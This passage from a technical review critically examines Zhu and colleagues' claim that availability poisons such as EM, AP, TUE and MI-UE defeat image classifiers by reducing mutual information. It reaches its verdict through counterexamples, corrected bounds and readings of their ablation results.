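\* Recalculated from Zhu and colleagues' published figures; these values do not appear in their paper.

Two unrelated rankings of eight items reach a correlation of 0.57 or more about 8% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. The ranks also exaggerate tiny differences. AP ranks above TUE in damage by 0.04 percentage points, far less than the change a different training recipe can cause. The estimates separate harmful noise from harmless noise better than they predict which of two effective poisons will do more harm.

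### Lowering the information on purpose

A correlation across existing poisons cannot show what causes the failure, because the poisons differ in many other ways. Zhu and colleagues therefore modified two of these poisons. While crafting the noise, they trained a MINE network alongside the usual ResNet-18 and adjusted the noise both to meet the poison's normal objective and to lower MINE's estimate of mutual information.

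With this extra term, the estimated mutual information for EM fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336, and clean test accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. For AP, the estimate fell from 0.5871 to 0.5183 and accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%. The AP result provides little evidence about the cause, since accuracy was already close to chance. The EM result is more informative because the poison became clearly stronger when the added term lowered the estimate.

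The extra term may have changed more than the mutual information. An easy way to make poisoned features independent of clean ones is to give all poisoned frog images nearly the same features, regardless of the original image. This would lower the mutual information, but it would also shrink the within-class covariance and could make the noise a clearer signal of the label. Either change might weaken the victim model even if the loss of information had no effect. Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy and estimated mutual information for these modified poisons, so their results cannot show which change was responsible. A stricter test would lower the mutual information while holding the separability of the noise and the spread of the features constant.

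The modified EM also doesn't fit the pattern. Its estimate is well below ordinary AP's (0.5336 against 0.5871), yet it leaves higher accuracy (15.62% against 11.21%). Lowering the estimate made each poison stronger than its original version, but the estimate does not determine accuracy across different poisons.

### Slicing is not a neutral shortcut

Goldfeld and Greenewald proved that sliced mutual information never exceeds ordinary mutual information and is zero only when the two variables are independent. But they warned that it "should not be treated as a proxy of MI", because the gap between the two measures can be arbitrarily large.

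In the clean baseline, the training data contain no perturbation, so Z' equals Z, and knowing one vector reveals the other completely. For continuous features, the ordinary mutual information is therefore infinite. Sliced mutual information is finite because it compares two different random projections of the same vector.

Sliced information depends on how the features vary, even when Z' is an exact copy of Z and the poisoning has destroyed nothing. Suppose the features are Gaussian and vary equally along all 512 directions. Two random projections are then almost uncorrelated, and Goldfeld and Greenewald's formula for Gaussian variables gives a sliced information of about 0.001 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If the features vary equally along only two of the 512 directions, the same formula gives ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

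Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, reached a similar conclusion from extensive tests. They found that sliced mutual information favours redundancy over informative content, saturates easily and can fail to rise when dependence increases. In some cases it did worse than an ordinary correlation coefficient.

Applying a fixed function to one variable cannot increase ordinary mutual information, but it can increase sliced mutual information if it rearranges the data so that random projections reveal more. Each poison produces a different victim network, with its own g, so a gap in sliced mutual information between two poisons may reflect a loss of information, a different arrangement of the features, or both.

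### Too few images per cell

The histogram adds an upward bias, which Treves and Panzeri analysed in 1995. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins together twice. One time in four, both coins land on a different side the second time, so the record shows a perfect relationship and the histogram estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the coins are independent and the true value is zero. Chance patterns in small samples look like dependence, and these errors do not cancel out because the estimate cannot be negative.

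The grid for I(Z, Z') has 10,000 cells for each pair of directions. Zhu and colleagues do not say how many images they used, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so there was at most half an image per cell on average. With 5,000 independent pairs spread evenly over the grid, the expected estimate is about 0.99 nats, even though the true value is zero. If the values follow bell curves, which leave the outer cells nearly empty, the expected estimate is about half as large. Zhu and colleagues' estimates range from 0.50 to 0.71, so bias could account for a large part of them.

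This bias can differ between poisons and so distort the comparison, because it depends on how many cells the images occupy, which in turn depends on the shape of the projected features. A few outlying images can stretch the range of a projection and crowd the rest into a small part of the grid, which lowers the estimate even if the relationship between Z and Z' is unchanged.

A simple control for histogram bias would be to shuffle the poisoned images within each class, so that each clean frog is paired with the poisoned version of some other frog, and repeat the calculation. Shuffling removes the relationship but keeps the shape of both distributions, so any mutual information still measured is bias and can be subtracted. Zhu and colleagues do not report such a control, but their kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates, which use no cells, show a similar pattern. Histogram bias is therefore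 unlikely to explain the whole difference between clean and poisoned data, though it makes the individual values hard to interpret.

### Binned information tracks clustering

Work on hidden layers revealed another problem that more images would not solve. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that I(X, T) rises early in training and then falls, as if the network were compressing its input. Saxe and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that this fall depended mainly on the activation function. It appeared with functions such as tanh, which flatten at both ends and so push many outputs into the outermost bins.

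*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explained why the fall in I(X, T) could not be a real loss of information. A trained network normally has no randomness, so T is a fixed function of X. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, different inputs almost always produce different outputs, even if the difference is tiny. I(X, T) is then infinite for continuous inputs. For a finite dataset, it equals the entropy of the dataset, whatever the network has learned.

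The same reasoning applies to poisoned features. Each clean image has exactly one poisoned version. As long as g never gives two images identical features, each z identifies one z', and the mutual information within a class of 5,000 images is log₂ 5,000 = 12.3 bits. The value is the same for clean data, random noise and every poison in the table. The ReLU in a ResNet-18 sets negative values to zero, so two images could in principle have identical features. This would have to be common to produce the differences in the table.

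No network is needed to see that class-wide random noise preserves the information in an image. The poisoned image is X + v, where v is the same for every image of the class, so anyone who knows v can subtract it and recover X, except for pixels that hit the limits of the colour range. Training on these images still reduces test accuracy to chance.

If the exact quantity hardly changes, the estimates must reflect something that appears only at a coarser resolution. Goldfeld and colleagues identified this as clustering. Features spread over many bins have high binned entropy, which falls when the features of a class bunch together in a few bins.

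Goldfeld and colleagues showed this with a single tanh neuron that had to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. They added a little Gaussian noise to the neuron's output to make the mutual information finite and meaningful. During training, the outputs for the three inputs of the first class moved apart and then merged one after another, and the mutual information dipped with each merger. In larger noisy networks, the mutual information also rose as the features spread out and fell as they clustered, and the binned entropy rose and fell with it.

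The amount of clustering a histogram shows depends on how its bins are set. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that using a single range of equal bins is misleading when ReLU layers differ in scale. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen found that the choice of binning can support or contradict the claim that hidden layers compress their input. Zhu and colleagues say their projected values lie between 0 and 1. If they rescaled each projection to fill this interval, a uniformly tighter cluster would produce the same histogram as a looser one, and the histogram would show only changes in the cluster's shape.

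The estimates still have some value, because the final layer h is linear and also cannot exploit arbitrarily fine differences between features. A coarse measure may therefore come closer to what the classifier can use than exact mutual information does. But in that case, saying that poisoning lowers the estimated information may be largely another way of saying that it changes how the features of each class are spread.

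Such a change does not have to harm generalisation. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a small tanh network with a little internal noise on clean data, and it reached 97% test accuracy even though its features clustered tightly. When they constrained the weights of each layer to stay close to orthonormal, the clustering and the fall in information largely disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%.

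## The bound from mutual information to test error

Estimates alone cannot show that losing mutual information causes errors, so Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem. It concerns a classifier f = h∘g trained on poisoned data. If R(clean) and R(poisoned) are its error rates on the two kinds of image, then under four premises

R(clean) ≤ R(poisoned) − 4 I(Z, Z') + 4 H(Y) + ½ d(Z, Z').

The first term on the right is close to zero because the network has learned to fit poisoned images. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats for ten equally common classes, and the poisoner does not change it. The divergence d lies between 0 and 2 and measures how differently the clean and poisoned features are distributed. Zhu and colleagues expect d to rise as the mutual information I(Z, Z') falls, so they concentrate on I(Z, Z'). Lowering I(Z, Z') raises the right-hand side, and they conclude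 that a poisoner who wants high clean error must reduce the mutual information.

### The origin in domain adaptation

The theorem adapts a result about models that learn from one distribution and are then used on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on the email of existing users (the source) and applied to the email of a new user (the target). For any classifier in a chosen family, and leaving aside a term for limited sample size, they proved that

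target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ.

Here λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. The divergence d compares how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. If some pair disagrees on 5% of source inputs and 80% of target inputs, d is at least 2 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 1.5.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. A classifier h can be wrong on a target input only if h* is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½ d higher than on the source, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

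For poisoning, the source is the poisoned data and the target is the clean data. If the family contains every ResNet-18, λ can be small. Liu and colleagues' half-poisoned network classified 89.73% of clean test images correctly, compared with 12.77% for a network trained only on PIL images. If the half-poisoned network also classified poisoned images almost perfectly, λ is at most about 0.10. The bound can then hold for the PIL-only network only if ½ d is at least about 0.77. In the original theory, the divergence must therefore account for most of this failure.

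Zhu and colleagues replace λ with 4H(Y) − 4I(Z, Z'). They take this step from *Domain Adaptation via Maximizing Surrogate Mutual Information* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which adapts models to new data by maximising the mutual information between features. Zhu and colleagues state the lemma using I(Z₁, Z₂), where Z₁ and Z₂ are the features of two inputs drawn from an equal mixture of the two distributions.

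Such a lemma makes sense if the two inputs are different images that have only their class in common. Z₂ then contains no information about Z₁ beyond what the class provides, so I(Z₁, Z₂) is at most I(Z₁, Y). Therefore H(Y) − I(Z₁, Z₂) is at least H(Y|Z₁), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known. By a standard inequality, the best possible classifier has an error of at most half this uncertainty, measured in bits. Since λ is twice the average error on the mixture, it is at most H(Y) − I(Z₁, Z₂) in bits if the family contains that best classifier, so the factor of 4 is much larger than necessary.

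An image and its poisoned copy share far more than their class. For example, both may show the same frog in the same pose against the same background. I(Z, Z') can therefore be much larger than H(Y), while I(Z₁, Z₂) cannot.

### The four premises

The theorem on test error assumes that the clean features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. This cannot be exactly true for a ResNet-18, whose features are averages of ReLU outputs and therefore never negative. Zhu and colleagues argue that normalisation layers give features a covariance structure similar to that of a Gaussian, but they make this argument for a separate theorem about covariance. Unlike the theorem on test error, that theorem includes an error term for departures from the Gaussian shape.

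The second premise is that poisoning shifts all features of a class by a fixed amount and adds Gaussian noise:

Z' = Z + N(μ₂, Σ₂),

where μ₂ and Σ₂ may differ between classes. The proof treats this noise as independent of Z. If the clean features have covariance Σ₁, the poisoned ones have Σ₁ + Σ₂, so poisoning can only widen the spread of a class. Yet Zhu and colleagues report that every poison they measured has a lower feature covariance than clean data. This may not be a strict contradiction, because the premise compares clean and poisoned features in a single network, while the clean baseline probably comes from a network trained on clean data. But it does suggest that independent added noise is a poor model of what poisoning does.

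The third premise is that the features of the averaged image, g((X + X')/2), have at least as much entropy as the averaged features, (Z + Z')/2. Zhu and colleagues justify this by comparing the averaged image to mixup, a training technique that blends two images, and argue that a network is relatively uncertain about such blends. But mixup normally blends two different photographs, while X and X' are the same photograph without and with the perturbation, so their average is X + δ/2, the original with the perturbation at half strength. There is no obvious reason for a network to be especially uncertain about this image.

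Finally, the determinant of Σ₂ must be at least (2/πe)^d, where d is now the number of features. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, its variance must be at least 0.234. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the features to keep the determinant away from zero, but this may not be enough to reach the required value. If the determinant is not zero, anyone can meet the condition by multiplying all features by a large enough constant and dividing the weights of h by the same constant. This changes neither the predictions nor the mutual information, so the condition restricts the scale of the features and not the poison.

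### Two steps in the proof

The proof applies the lemma to the averaged image, but the lemma is about a mixture of the clean and poisoned distributions. A sample from the mixture is either a clean image or a poisoned one, so its noise is either absent or at full strength, while the averaged image always has noise at half strength. The distribution of averaged images therefore generally has different features and a different entropy from an equal mixture of clean and poisoned images.

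The proof also uses the averaged image as both members of the pair, so I(Z₁, Z₂) becomes the mutual information of a variable with itself. Zhu and colleagues set this equal to the variable's entropy, which is correct for a discrete variable such as a coin toss. But for continuous features the mutual information is infinite, as it is for clean data, where Z' equals Z.

The proof uses differential entropy, the entropy of continuous variables, which the Gaussian formula gives. It is finite, can be negative and depends on the units. Doubling the values of all 512 features of a ResNet-18 raises it by 512 ln 2 ≈ 355 nats, although the features carry no more information than before. The proof needs I(Z, Z') to be no larger than this entropy, which the determinant premise is meant to guarantee. The lemma cannot apply to a continuous variable paired with itself, because their mutual information is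 infinite and would make the upper limit on the error rate minus infinity.

The proof also contains a smaller, harmless error. It gives (Z + Z')/2 a covariance of (2Σ₁ + Σ₂)/4 within each class, which would be correct if Z and Z' were independent. They are not independent under the second premise, and the correct covariance is Σ₁ + Σ₂/4. Because this is larger, the inequality that Zhu and colleagues need at this point still holds.

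### A counterexample

A simple example meets all four premises but contradicts the theorem, so a different proof would not fix these problems. Suppose there are two equally common classes, furry and not furry, and the network has a single feature. On clean images, this feature is Gaussian with variance 1, centred on +10 for furry images and −10 for non-furry ones. Poisoning subtracts 20 from the feature of every furry image, adds 20 to that of every non-furry image, and adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.25 to both.

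When a perturbation flips the sign of the fur feature in every image, the two classes swap places. A classifier trained on the poisoned data learns that negative values mean fur, so it makes almost no mistakes on that data but misclassifies almost all clean images.

The noise variance of 0.25 exceeds the required 0.234. If the feature extractor returns its input unchanged, the entropy premise holds too, because averaging the inputs is then the same as averaging the features. Knowing Z reveals the class of Z', which is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and also something about its position within the class, which is worth ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.805 nats. The total is 1.498 nats. Half the divergence is only about 0.03, because the clean and poisoned features occupy almost the same places and only their labels differ. The bound is therefore

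R(clean) ≤ 0 − 4 × 1.498 + 4 × 0.693 + 0.03 ≈ −3.2.

The actual error rate is almost 1, and no error rate can be negative. Using only the information within classes, as the published estimates do, would give a limit of about −0.4, which is also impossible. Real poisons cannot move features this freely, but the theorem does not limit the size of the shift.

### Ten classes and the published estimates

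In the formula as printed, the information and entropy terms alone add up to more than 1, the highest possible error rate, so the bound does not constrain the test error for either clean data or MI-UE. For ten classes, 4H(Y) is 9.21 nats. The mutual information estimate for clean data is 0.7122, so the two terms add up to 9.21 − 4 × 0.7122 = 6.36. For MI-UE they add up to 7.22.

The difference between these two results is 0.86, which happens to be close to the 84.5 points by which MI-UE lowers accuracy, but the two figures are not close for other training data. The difference is 0.29 for EM, which lowers accuracy by 70 points, and 0.15 for random noise, which lowers it by a third of a point.

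The results are so large because the estimates cover only the information within classes. If both clean and poisoned features determine the class, as Zhu and colleagues assume when they average, the full quantity is

I(Z, Z') = H(Y) + I(Z, Z' | Y).

Putting this into the theorem cancels the two H(Y) terms and leaves

R(clean) ≤ R(poisoned) − 4 I(Z, Z' | Y) + ½ d(Z, Z').

The table compares the two versions before the divergence is added. The last two columns are recalculated from the published estimates and do not appear in the paper by Zhu and colleagues.

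| Training data | Measured clean error | Terms as printed | With class information restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.056 | 6.36 | −2.85 |
| Random noise | 0.059 | 6.51 | −2.70 |
| EM | 0.758 | 6.65 | −2.56 |
| AP | 0.888 | 6.86 | −2.35 |
| MI-UE | 0.901 | 7.22 | −1.99 |

Half the divergence can add at most 1 to the bound, so the corrected version gives a negative upper limit on the error of every poisoned network. The information within classes would have to be at most (1 − 0.9)/4 = 0.025 nats for the bound to allow an error of 90%. The lowest published estimate, 0.4969 for MI-UE, is about twenty times that. Histogram bias may have inflated the estimate, but the exact value is probably much higher, up to 8.5 nats (12.3 bits) for a class of 5,000 images.

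If only the poisoned features determine the class, as is more likely in a network that misclassifies most clean images, the terms that replace λ become

4 H(Y|Z) − 4 I(Z, Z' | Y).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the clean features, which would lead to errors. The second term, which Zhu and colleagues estimate, concerns only telling apart images of the same class, such as one frog from another. A classifier does not need to do that, so there is no reason to expect this ability to reduce its error.

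### Allowing errors and forcing them

Even if the upper bound on clean test error were correct, it would support only part of the conclusion. High error would require low mutual information, but low mutual information would not have to produce high error, because an upper bound limits the error without showing that the error reaches that limit.

Zhu and colleagues measured a ResNet-18 trained normally on EM images, which has an information estimate of 0.6400 and misclassifies 75.8% of clean images. With adversarial training on the same poison, the estimate is slightly lower, at 0.6309, but the error is only 15.4%. If the divergence is the same for both networks, the printed bound is slightly looser for the more accurate one.

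Showing that a poison must cause failure requires a lower bound on the error. The lower bounds from domain adaptation do not help here. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) bounds the target error from above and below. In its example, a source error of 0.2 and a very small divergence put the target error between 0.186 and 0.21. A larger divergence widens this range in both directions, because the target can also be easier than the source. When the source error is close to zero, as it is for a network that has fitted its poisoned data, the lower bound is of no use. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a lower bound on the combined error from differences in how common each label is in the two domains. Availability poisoning does not change the labels, so there are no such differences.

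A more useful lower bound comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For ten classes and an error rate e, it states that

H(Y|Z) ≤ −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e ln 9.

If the poisoned features Z' determine the label Y, the clean features Z cannot carry more information about Y than about Z', so I(Z, Y) is at most I(Z, Z'). If the full I(Z, Z') is at most 0.51 nats, every classifier that uses the clean features must therefore get at least half of the images wrong. At 0.09 nats, the minimum is about three quarters. The limits hold without assuming Gaussian features or added noise.

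The published estimate for MI-UE is below 0.51, but the limits do not apply to this estimate because it leaves out the class information. The omission is clear from the clean baseline, which classifies 94.45% of images correctly. By the same inequality, its features must carry at least 1.97 nats about the label, but its published estimate is 0.7122.

The quantity to measure is therefore I(Z, Y), the information about the label that remains in a poisoned network's features for clean images. If it is close to zero, no final layer could classify clean images well, and the loss of information would explain the failure. If it is high, the features are still usable and h has learned to map them to the wrong labels, as in the example with the swapped classes.

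## Within-class covariance

Lowering mutual information directly is difficult, because the available estimators are biased and give gradient descent poor guidance. Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a substitute that a poisoner can control more easily. They chose the within-class covariance, the spread of the poisoned features of one class around that class's mean, and offered a theorem to connect it with I(Z, Z'). As printed, the theorem is

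I(Z, Z') ≤ (d/2) ln(2πe) + ½ E[ln det Σ_Y] + H(Z'|Z) + E[C_Y] √ε.

Here d is the number of features, Σ_Y is the covariance matrix of the poisoned features of class Y, and E averages over the classes. H(Z'|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about an image's poisoned features given its clean features. The last term allows for features that are not exactly Gaussian.

The architecture fixes d, and Zhu and colleagues treat H(Z'|Z) as a constant, so a poisoner can change only the covariance. On this reading, moving the poisoned frog images closer together in feature space lowers the upper bound on mutual information.

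### Deriving the bound

The derivation starts within a single class, such as frogs. There, the information that the clean features Z carry about the poisoned features Z' is H(Z'|Y) − H(Z'|Z, Y), the uncertainty about Z' minus the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If the poisoned features are Gaussian, H(Z'|Y) equals (d/2) ln(2πe) + ½ ln det Σ_Y. Averaging over the classes gives the first two terms of the theorem, followed by −H(Z'|Z).

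The printed theorem has a plus sign in front of H(Z'|Z), which makes it false. The plus is probably a typo, because the proof by Zhu and colleagues gives a minus sign.

The derivation also treats the information within classes as the whole of I(Z, Z'). Like the theorem on test error, it omits the information that the features share about the class itself, which is at most H(Y). Adding H(Y) to the right-hand side corrects this. Since H(Y) is the same for every poison, the correction shifts the bound without changing how it depends on covariance.

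The allowance for non-Gaussian features has a more serious problem. The theorem assumes that the KL divergence from some Gaussian to the actual distribution of a class is at most ε. This divergence is finite only if the actual features, like the Gaussian's, can take values anywhere in the feature space. A ResNet-18's features are never negative, so the divergence is infinite and the assumption fails. The theorem is also uninformative for features that satisfy the assumption. A probability density that covers an unbounded space must come arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. C_Y contains the largest value of |ln p| over all the densities p that occur, so C_Y and the upper bound on the information are both infinite.

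A textbook result offers a way out. Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the Gaussian formula is an upper limit on H(Z'|Y) whatever the shape of the distribution. With Σ_Y as the actual covariance of the class, the corrected bound is

I(Z, Z') ≤ H(Y) + (d/2) ln(2πe) + ½ E[ln det Σ_Y] − H(Z'|Z, Y).

It needs no Gaussian features and no error term, but a smaller covariance now lowers the limit only if H(Z'|Z, Y) does not fall by as much.

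### The term that does not stay constant

Zhu and colleagues argue that H(Z'|Z) depends only on the method that generates the poison and the algorithm that trains the victim, so they treat it as constant once both are fixed, for example as EM noise and stochastic gradient descent. However, fixing both also fixes Σ_Y, apart from random variation between training runs. To change the covariance, the poisoner has to change the noise, which may also change H(Z'|Z). MI-UE, the poison that Zhu and colleagues derive from the theorem, is itself a new method of generating noise.

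Rescaling is the simplest case in which both terms change. If a ResNet-18 halves all 512 features and its final layer compensates, the covariance term and H(Z'|Z) both fall by 355 nats, and the mutual information does not change. With the printed plus sign, the upper limit would fall by 710 nats, and further halvings would eventually make it negative.

An example with a single feature covers the other cases. Let the clean feature Z follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the poisoned feature be

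Z' = aZ + sW,

where W is independent standard Gaussian noise. The number a sets how strongly the poisoned feature follows the clean one, and s sets the amount of unrelated variation. The variance of Z' is a² + s², and the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + a²/s²). There is only one class here, so H(Y) is zero, and because everything is Gaussian the corrected bound equals the true information exactly. The last column of the table gives the bound with the printed plus sign, without the error term, which exactly Gaussian features should not need.

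| a | s | Variance of Z' | H(Z'\|Z) in nats | Mutual information in nats | Bound with plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 2.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 1.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.88 | 0.80 | −0.96 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.00 | 2.11 | 0.11 | 4.34 |

When the signal weakens from a = 1 to a = 0.2 and the noise stays at 0.5, H(Z'|Z) is constant, the variance drops from 1.25 to 0.29, and almost all of the information disappears, as Zhu and colleagues expect.

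If the noise also shrinks to a fifth of its size, the variance falls further, to 0.05, but the information returns to 0.80 nats because the signal and noise are both 0.2 times those in the first row. This case also shows that the plus sign is wrong, since it would give an upper limit of −0.96 nats, and information is never negative. If the signal stays at full strength while the noise grows to s = 2, the information falls to 0.11 nats even though the variance quadruples.

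Reducing within-class covariance lowers mutual information only if the unrelated variation does not shrink along with the signal. For example, a poison would destroy information if it made the network ignore the differences between clean frog images but left the poisoned images scattered for other reasons. If it instead pulled all the frog images towards a common centre while preserving their relative arrangement, covariance would fall but mutual information would stay the same.

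In an experiment, it is unclear what the noise W should be. Each clean image has exactly one poisoned copy, so clean features that identify the image also determine the poisoned features. For continuous features, this makes H(Z'|Z) minus infinity and the corrected bound infinite. To get a finite bound, the researcher has to add randomness or use a coarser resolution, and the result depends on the amount of randomness or the resolution chosen.

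When Zhu and colleagues plotted covariance against estimated information, every poison had lower values of both than clean data, and MI-UE had the lowest. The pattern fits their theorem, but each point comes from a separately trained network with its own feature scale. A fairer comparison would divide the within-class spread by something that scales with it, such as the distance between class means.

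### MI-UE as a test of the theory

The evidence from MI-UE is stronger than a correlation, because Zhu and colleagues designed the poison from the theory and then found that it worked. With the usual limit of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on it scores 9.95% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Halving the limit to 4/255 raises the score only to 10.49%, whereas Fowl and colleagues' AP left 40.14% at that limit in their own tests.

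As with EM, the poisoner alternates between training a stand-in network and adjusting the noise by PGD, here for 100 rounds. What differs from EM is the loss that the noise must lower. For image j in a batch of 512 images, this loss is

ln(1 + D_j / S_j) + ζ ln(1 + R_j).

S_j is the sum of exp(c/τ) over images of the same class as j, where c is the cosine similarity between the poisoned features of the two images. D_j is the same sum over images of other classes. R_j is a sum of Euclidean distances between the features of j and those of other images. The constants τ and ζ are both 0.1, so the distance term has a small weight. (The formula in the paper has plain dot products, which also grow with the length of the vectors, but Zhu and colleagues describe them as cosine similarities.)

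The theorem suggests penalising distances alone. Zhu and colleagues add the similarity term for a practical reason. Normalisation layers rescale features and can undo a reduction in distance, but cosine similarity ignores vector length. If all feature vectors have length 1, the total variance of a class equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its members, so raising the average similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the variance from 0.5 to 0.1. This is the strongest argument for treating the similarity term as a way to reduce covariance.

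A poisoner can also raise the similarity by strengthening the part of the features that all images of a class share. Suppose that each frog image's feature vector is the sum of a part shared by all frog images and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Take two frog images whose individual parts are also at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity is 0.5 if the shared part has length 1, and 0.9 if it has length 3. The individual parts are the same in both cases, so the covariance before rescaling and the mutual information within the class are the same too. A strong signal shared by all images of a class, like the longer shared part here, is what the shortcut account calls a shortcut.

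The similarity term also depends on how the classes differ from each other. With ten equally common classes, suppose that all pairs of images from the same class have similarity c₁ and all other pairs have similarity c₂. Leaving aside the comparison of each image with itself, the term is then approximately

ln(1 + 9 exp((c₂ − c₁)/τ)).

The loss depends only on the difference between c₁ and c₂. Making frog images 0.1 more similar to each other lowers it exactly as much as making frog and ship images 0.1 less similar. If every image in the batch had identical features, the within-class covariance would be zero and the mutual information would be as low as possible, but the term would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the same as if no two images had any similarity. Zhu and colleagues included the comparison between classes to prevent class collapse, in which different classes end up with the same features.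 This is sensible for building a poison, but it makes the result harder to interpret.

This loss does not include clean features, so MI-UE adjusts only how the poisoned features are arranged relative to one another. In the Gaussian example, the similarity term ignores scale, so it would be the same for the second and third rows. The distance term would favour the third row, which has the smaller variance but far more information. Even so, MI-UE has a lower information estimate than the modified versions of EM and AP, to which Zhu and colleagues added an explicit penalty on estimated information. The poisons differ in other ways, but this result would be expected if the estimates mostly reflect how tightly the poisoned features cluster.

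### What the ablation separates

Zhu and colleagues also made versions of MI-UE that each leave out one of the terms. The table shows the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on each version.

| Loss for the noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MI-UE | 9.95% | 1.17% | 1.03% |
| Without the distance term | 10.09% | 2.52% | 1.46% |
| Without the similarity term | 51.65% | 26.72% | 23.38% |

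The similarity term accounts for nearly all of the poison's effect. Removing the distance term changes CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.14 points, which is not meaningful because both versions reduce accuracy to chance level. Removing the similarity term makes the poison much weaker, though it still lowers accuracy by 43 points compared with clean data.

Increasing ζ, the weight on distance, does not strengthen the poison. The victim's accuracy stays between 9.95% and 10.31% for every value of ζ from 0 to 1, then rises to 45.90% at ζ = 10 and 45.47% at ζ = 100. If a smaller spread in Euclidean distance lowered the victim's accuracy, a poison that concentrates on reducing that spread should not be so much weaker.

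The covariance account could survive this ablation, depending on how the code computes R_j. In the printed formula, R_j runs over the whole batch, not just images of the same class, so it pulls frogs towards ships as well as towards other frogs. If the code does the same, the version without the similarity term pushes the classes together. Its weakness would then show that a poison must keep the classes apart, but would be little evidence about within-class covariance. If the code restricts R_j to one class, the ablation is direct evidence against raw Euclidean spread as the cause.

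The results favour angular alignment over covariance as the theorem defines it. They do not show whether similarity within classes or difference between classes matters, because the similarity term always rewards both. One could separate the two by training noise first to raise similarity within classes while holding similarity between classes fixed, and then to lower similarity between classes while holding similarity within them fixed. The ablation gives only accuracies, so it is unclear whether the weaker versions failed to reduce covariance or reduced it without lowering accuracy much.

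The shortcut account predicts the success of MI-UE just as well. A linear classifier that Zhu and colleagues fitted to MI-UE noise reached 99.89% training accuracy, and 99.91% on the poisoned images. Only TUE scored higher on both. So a poison designed to reduce mutual information was also one of the most linearly separable poisons they tested. AR remains the better evidence against the linear form of the shortcut account.

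### The class-wise separability criterion

*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (TUE; Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also arrives at tight classes and wide gaps, but starts from linear separability. Ren, Xu and colleagues wanted noise that was as separable by class as Yu and colleagues' synthetic patches, but that an optimiser could improve alongside other goals. They therefore needed a formula for separability, which they called the class-wise separability discriminant.

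For each class i, let the centroid be the average of all its perturbations, and let σ_i be the average Euclidean distance from a perturbation to that centroid. If d_ij is the distance between the centroids of classes i and j, the discriminant is the average over all pairs of classes of

(σ_i + σ_j) / d_ij.

A low value means the perturbations of each class are close together and far from those of other classes. If two classes both have σ = 1 and their centroids are 4 apart, the ratio is 0.5. Halving the spread of both classes or doubling the distance between their centroids would reduce it to 0.25.

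The discriminant is a ratio, so multiplying all the noise by a constant does not change it. It therefore avoids the scaling problem of the covariance theorem. Zhu and colleagues' covariance describes features inside a trained network, whereas the discriminant depends only on the pixel values of the perturbations, not on the photographs or the victim's network.

The discriminant clearly separates the harmful kind of random noise from the harmless kind. When every image of a class gets the same pattern, σ is zero and so is the discriminant. The 2023 theorem by Zhu and colleagues covers this limiting case. When each of 5,000 images per class gets its own random pattern, the patterns average out, so the centroids are almost identical and the discriminant is about √(2 × 5,000) = 100.

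AR noise is again the exception. If δ and −δ are equally common within a class, the perturbations average out as independent random patterns do, and the discriminant is also about 100. By this criterion, AR noise should be as harmless as random noise. Since it nevertheless works as a poison, neither a low discriminant nor linear separability is necessary for poisoning.

TUE adds the discriminant to the loss of contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by making it give similar features to two altered versions of the same image. Comparing TUE with UCL, an earlier poison that targets contrastive learning but ignores the labels, gives a good idea of what the discriminant contributes. Ren and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with labels on data poisoned by each method. UCL's noise barely affected accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but TUE's noise, which clusters by class, ruined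 it. When the noise was based on SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, accuracy was 92.86% for UCL and 10.67% for TUE. Two other contrastive methods gave similar results, with 92.62% and 10.06% for MoCo and 93.50% and 10.03% for SimSiam.

These figures are more direct evidence than the MI-UE ablation that class structure in the noise is a cause, although the discriminant, like the similarity term, changes spread and separation together. They support the mutual information account less, because TUE has one of the higher mutual information estimates among the poisons.

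In another experiment, Ren and colleagues shuffled the perturbations within each class, so that each frog image received the noise made for a different frog image. Each class kept the same set of perturbations, so its discriminant and the linear separability of the noise were unchanged. With TUE, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 10.67% to 10.16%, and the synthetic patches also remained effective. With EM, accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.59% to 21.63% on CIFAR-100. Part of EM's effect therefore depends on how the noise fits the image it was made for, which no measure of the perturbations alone can capture.

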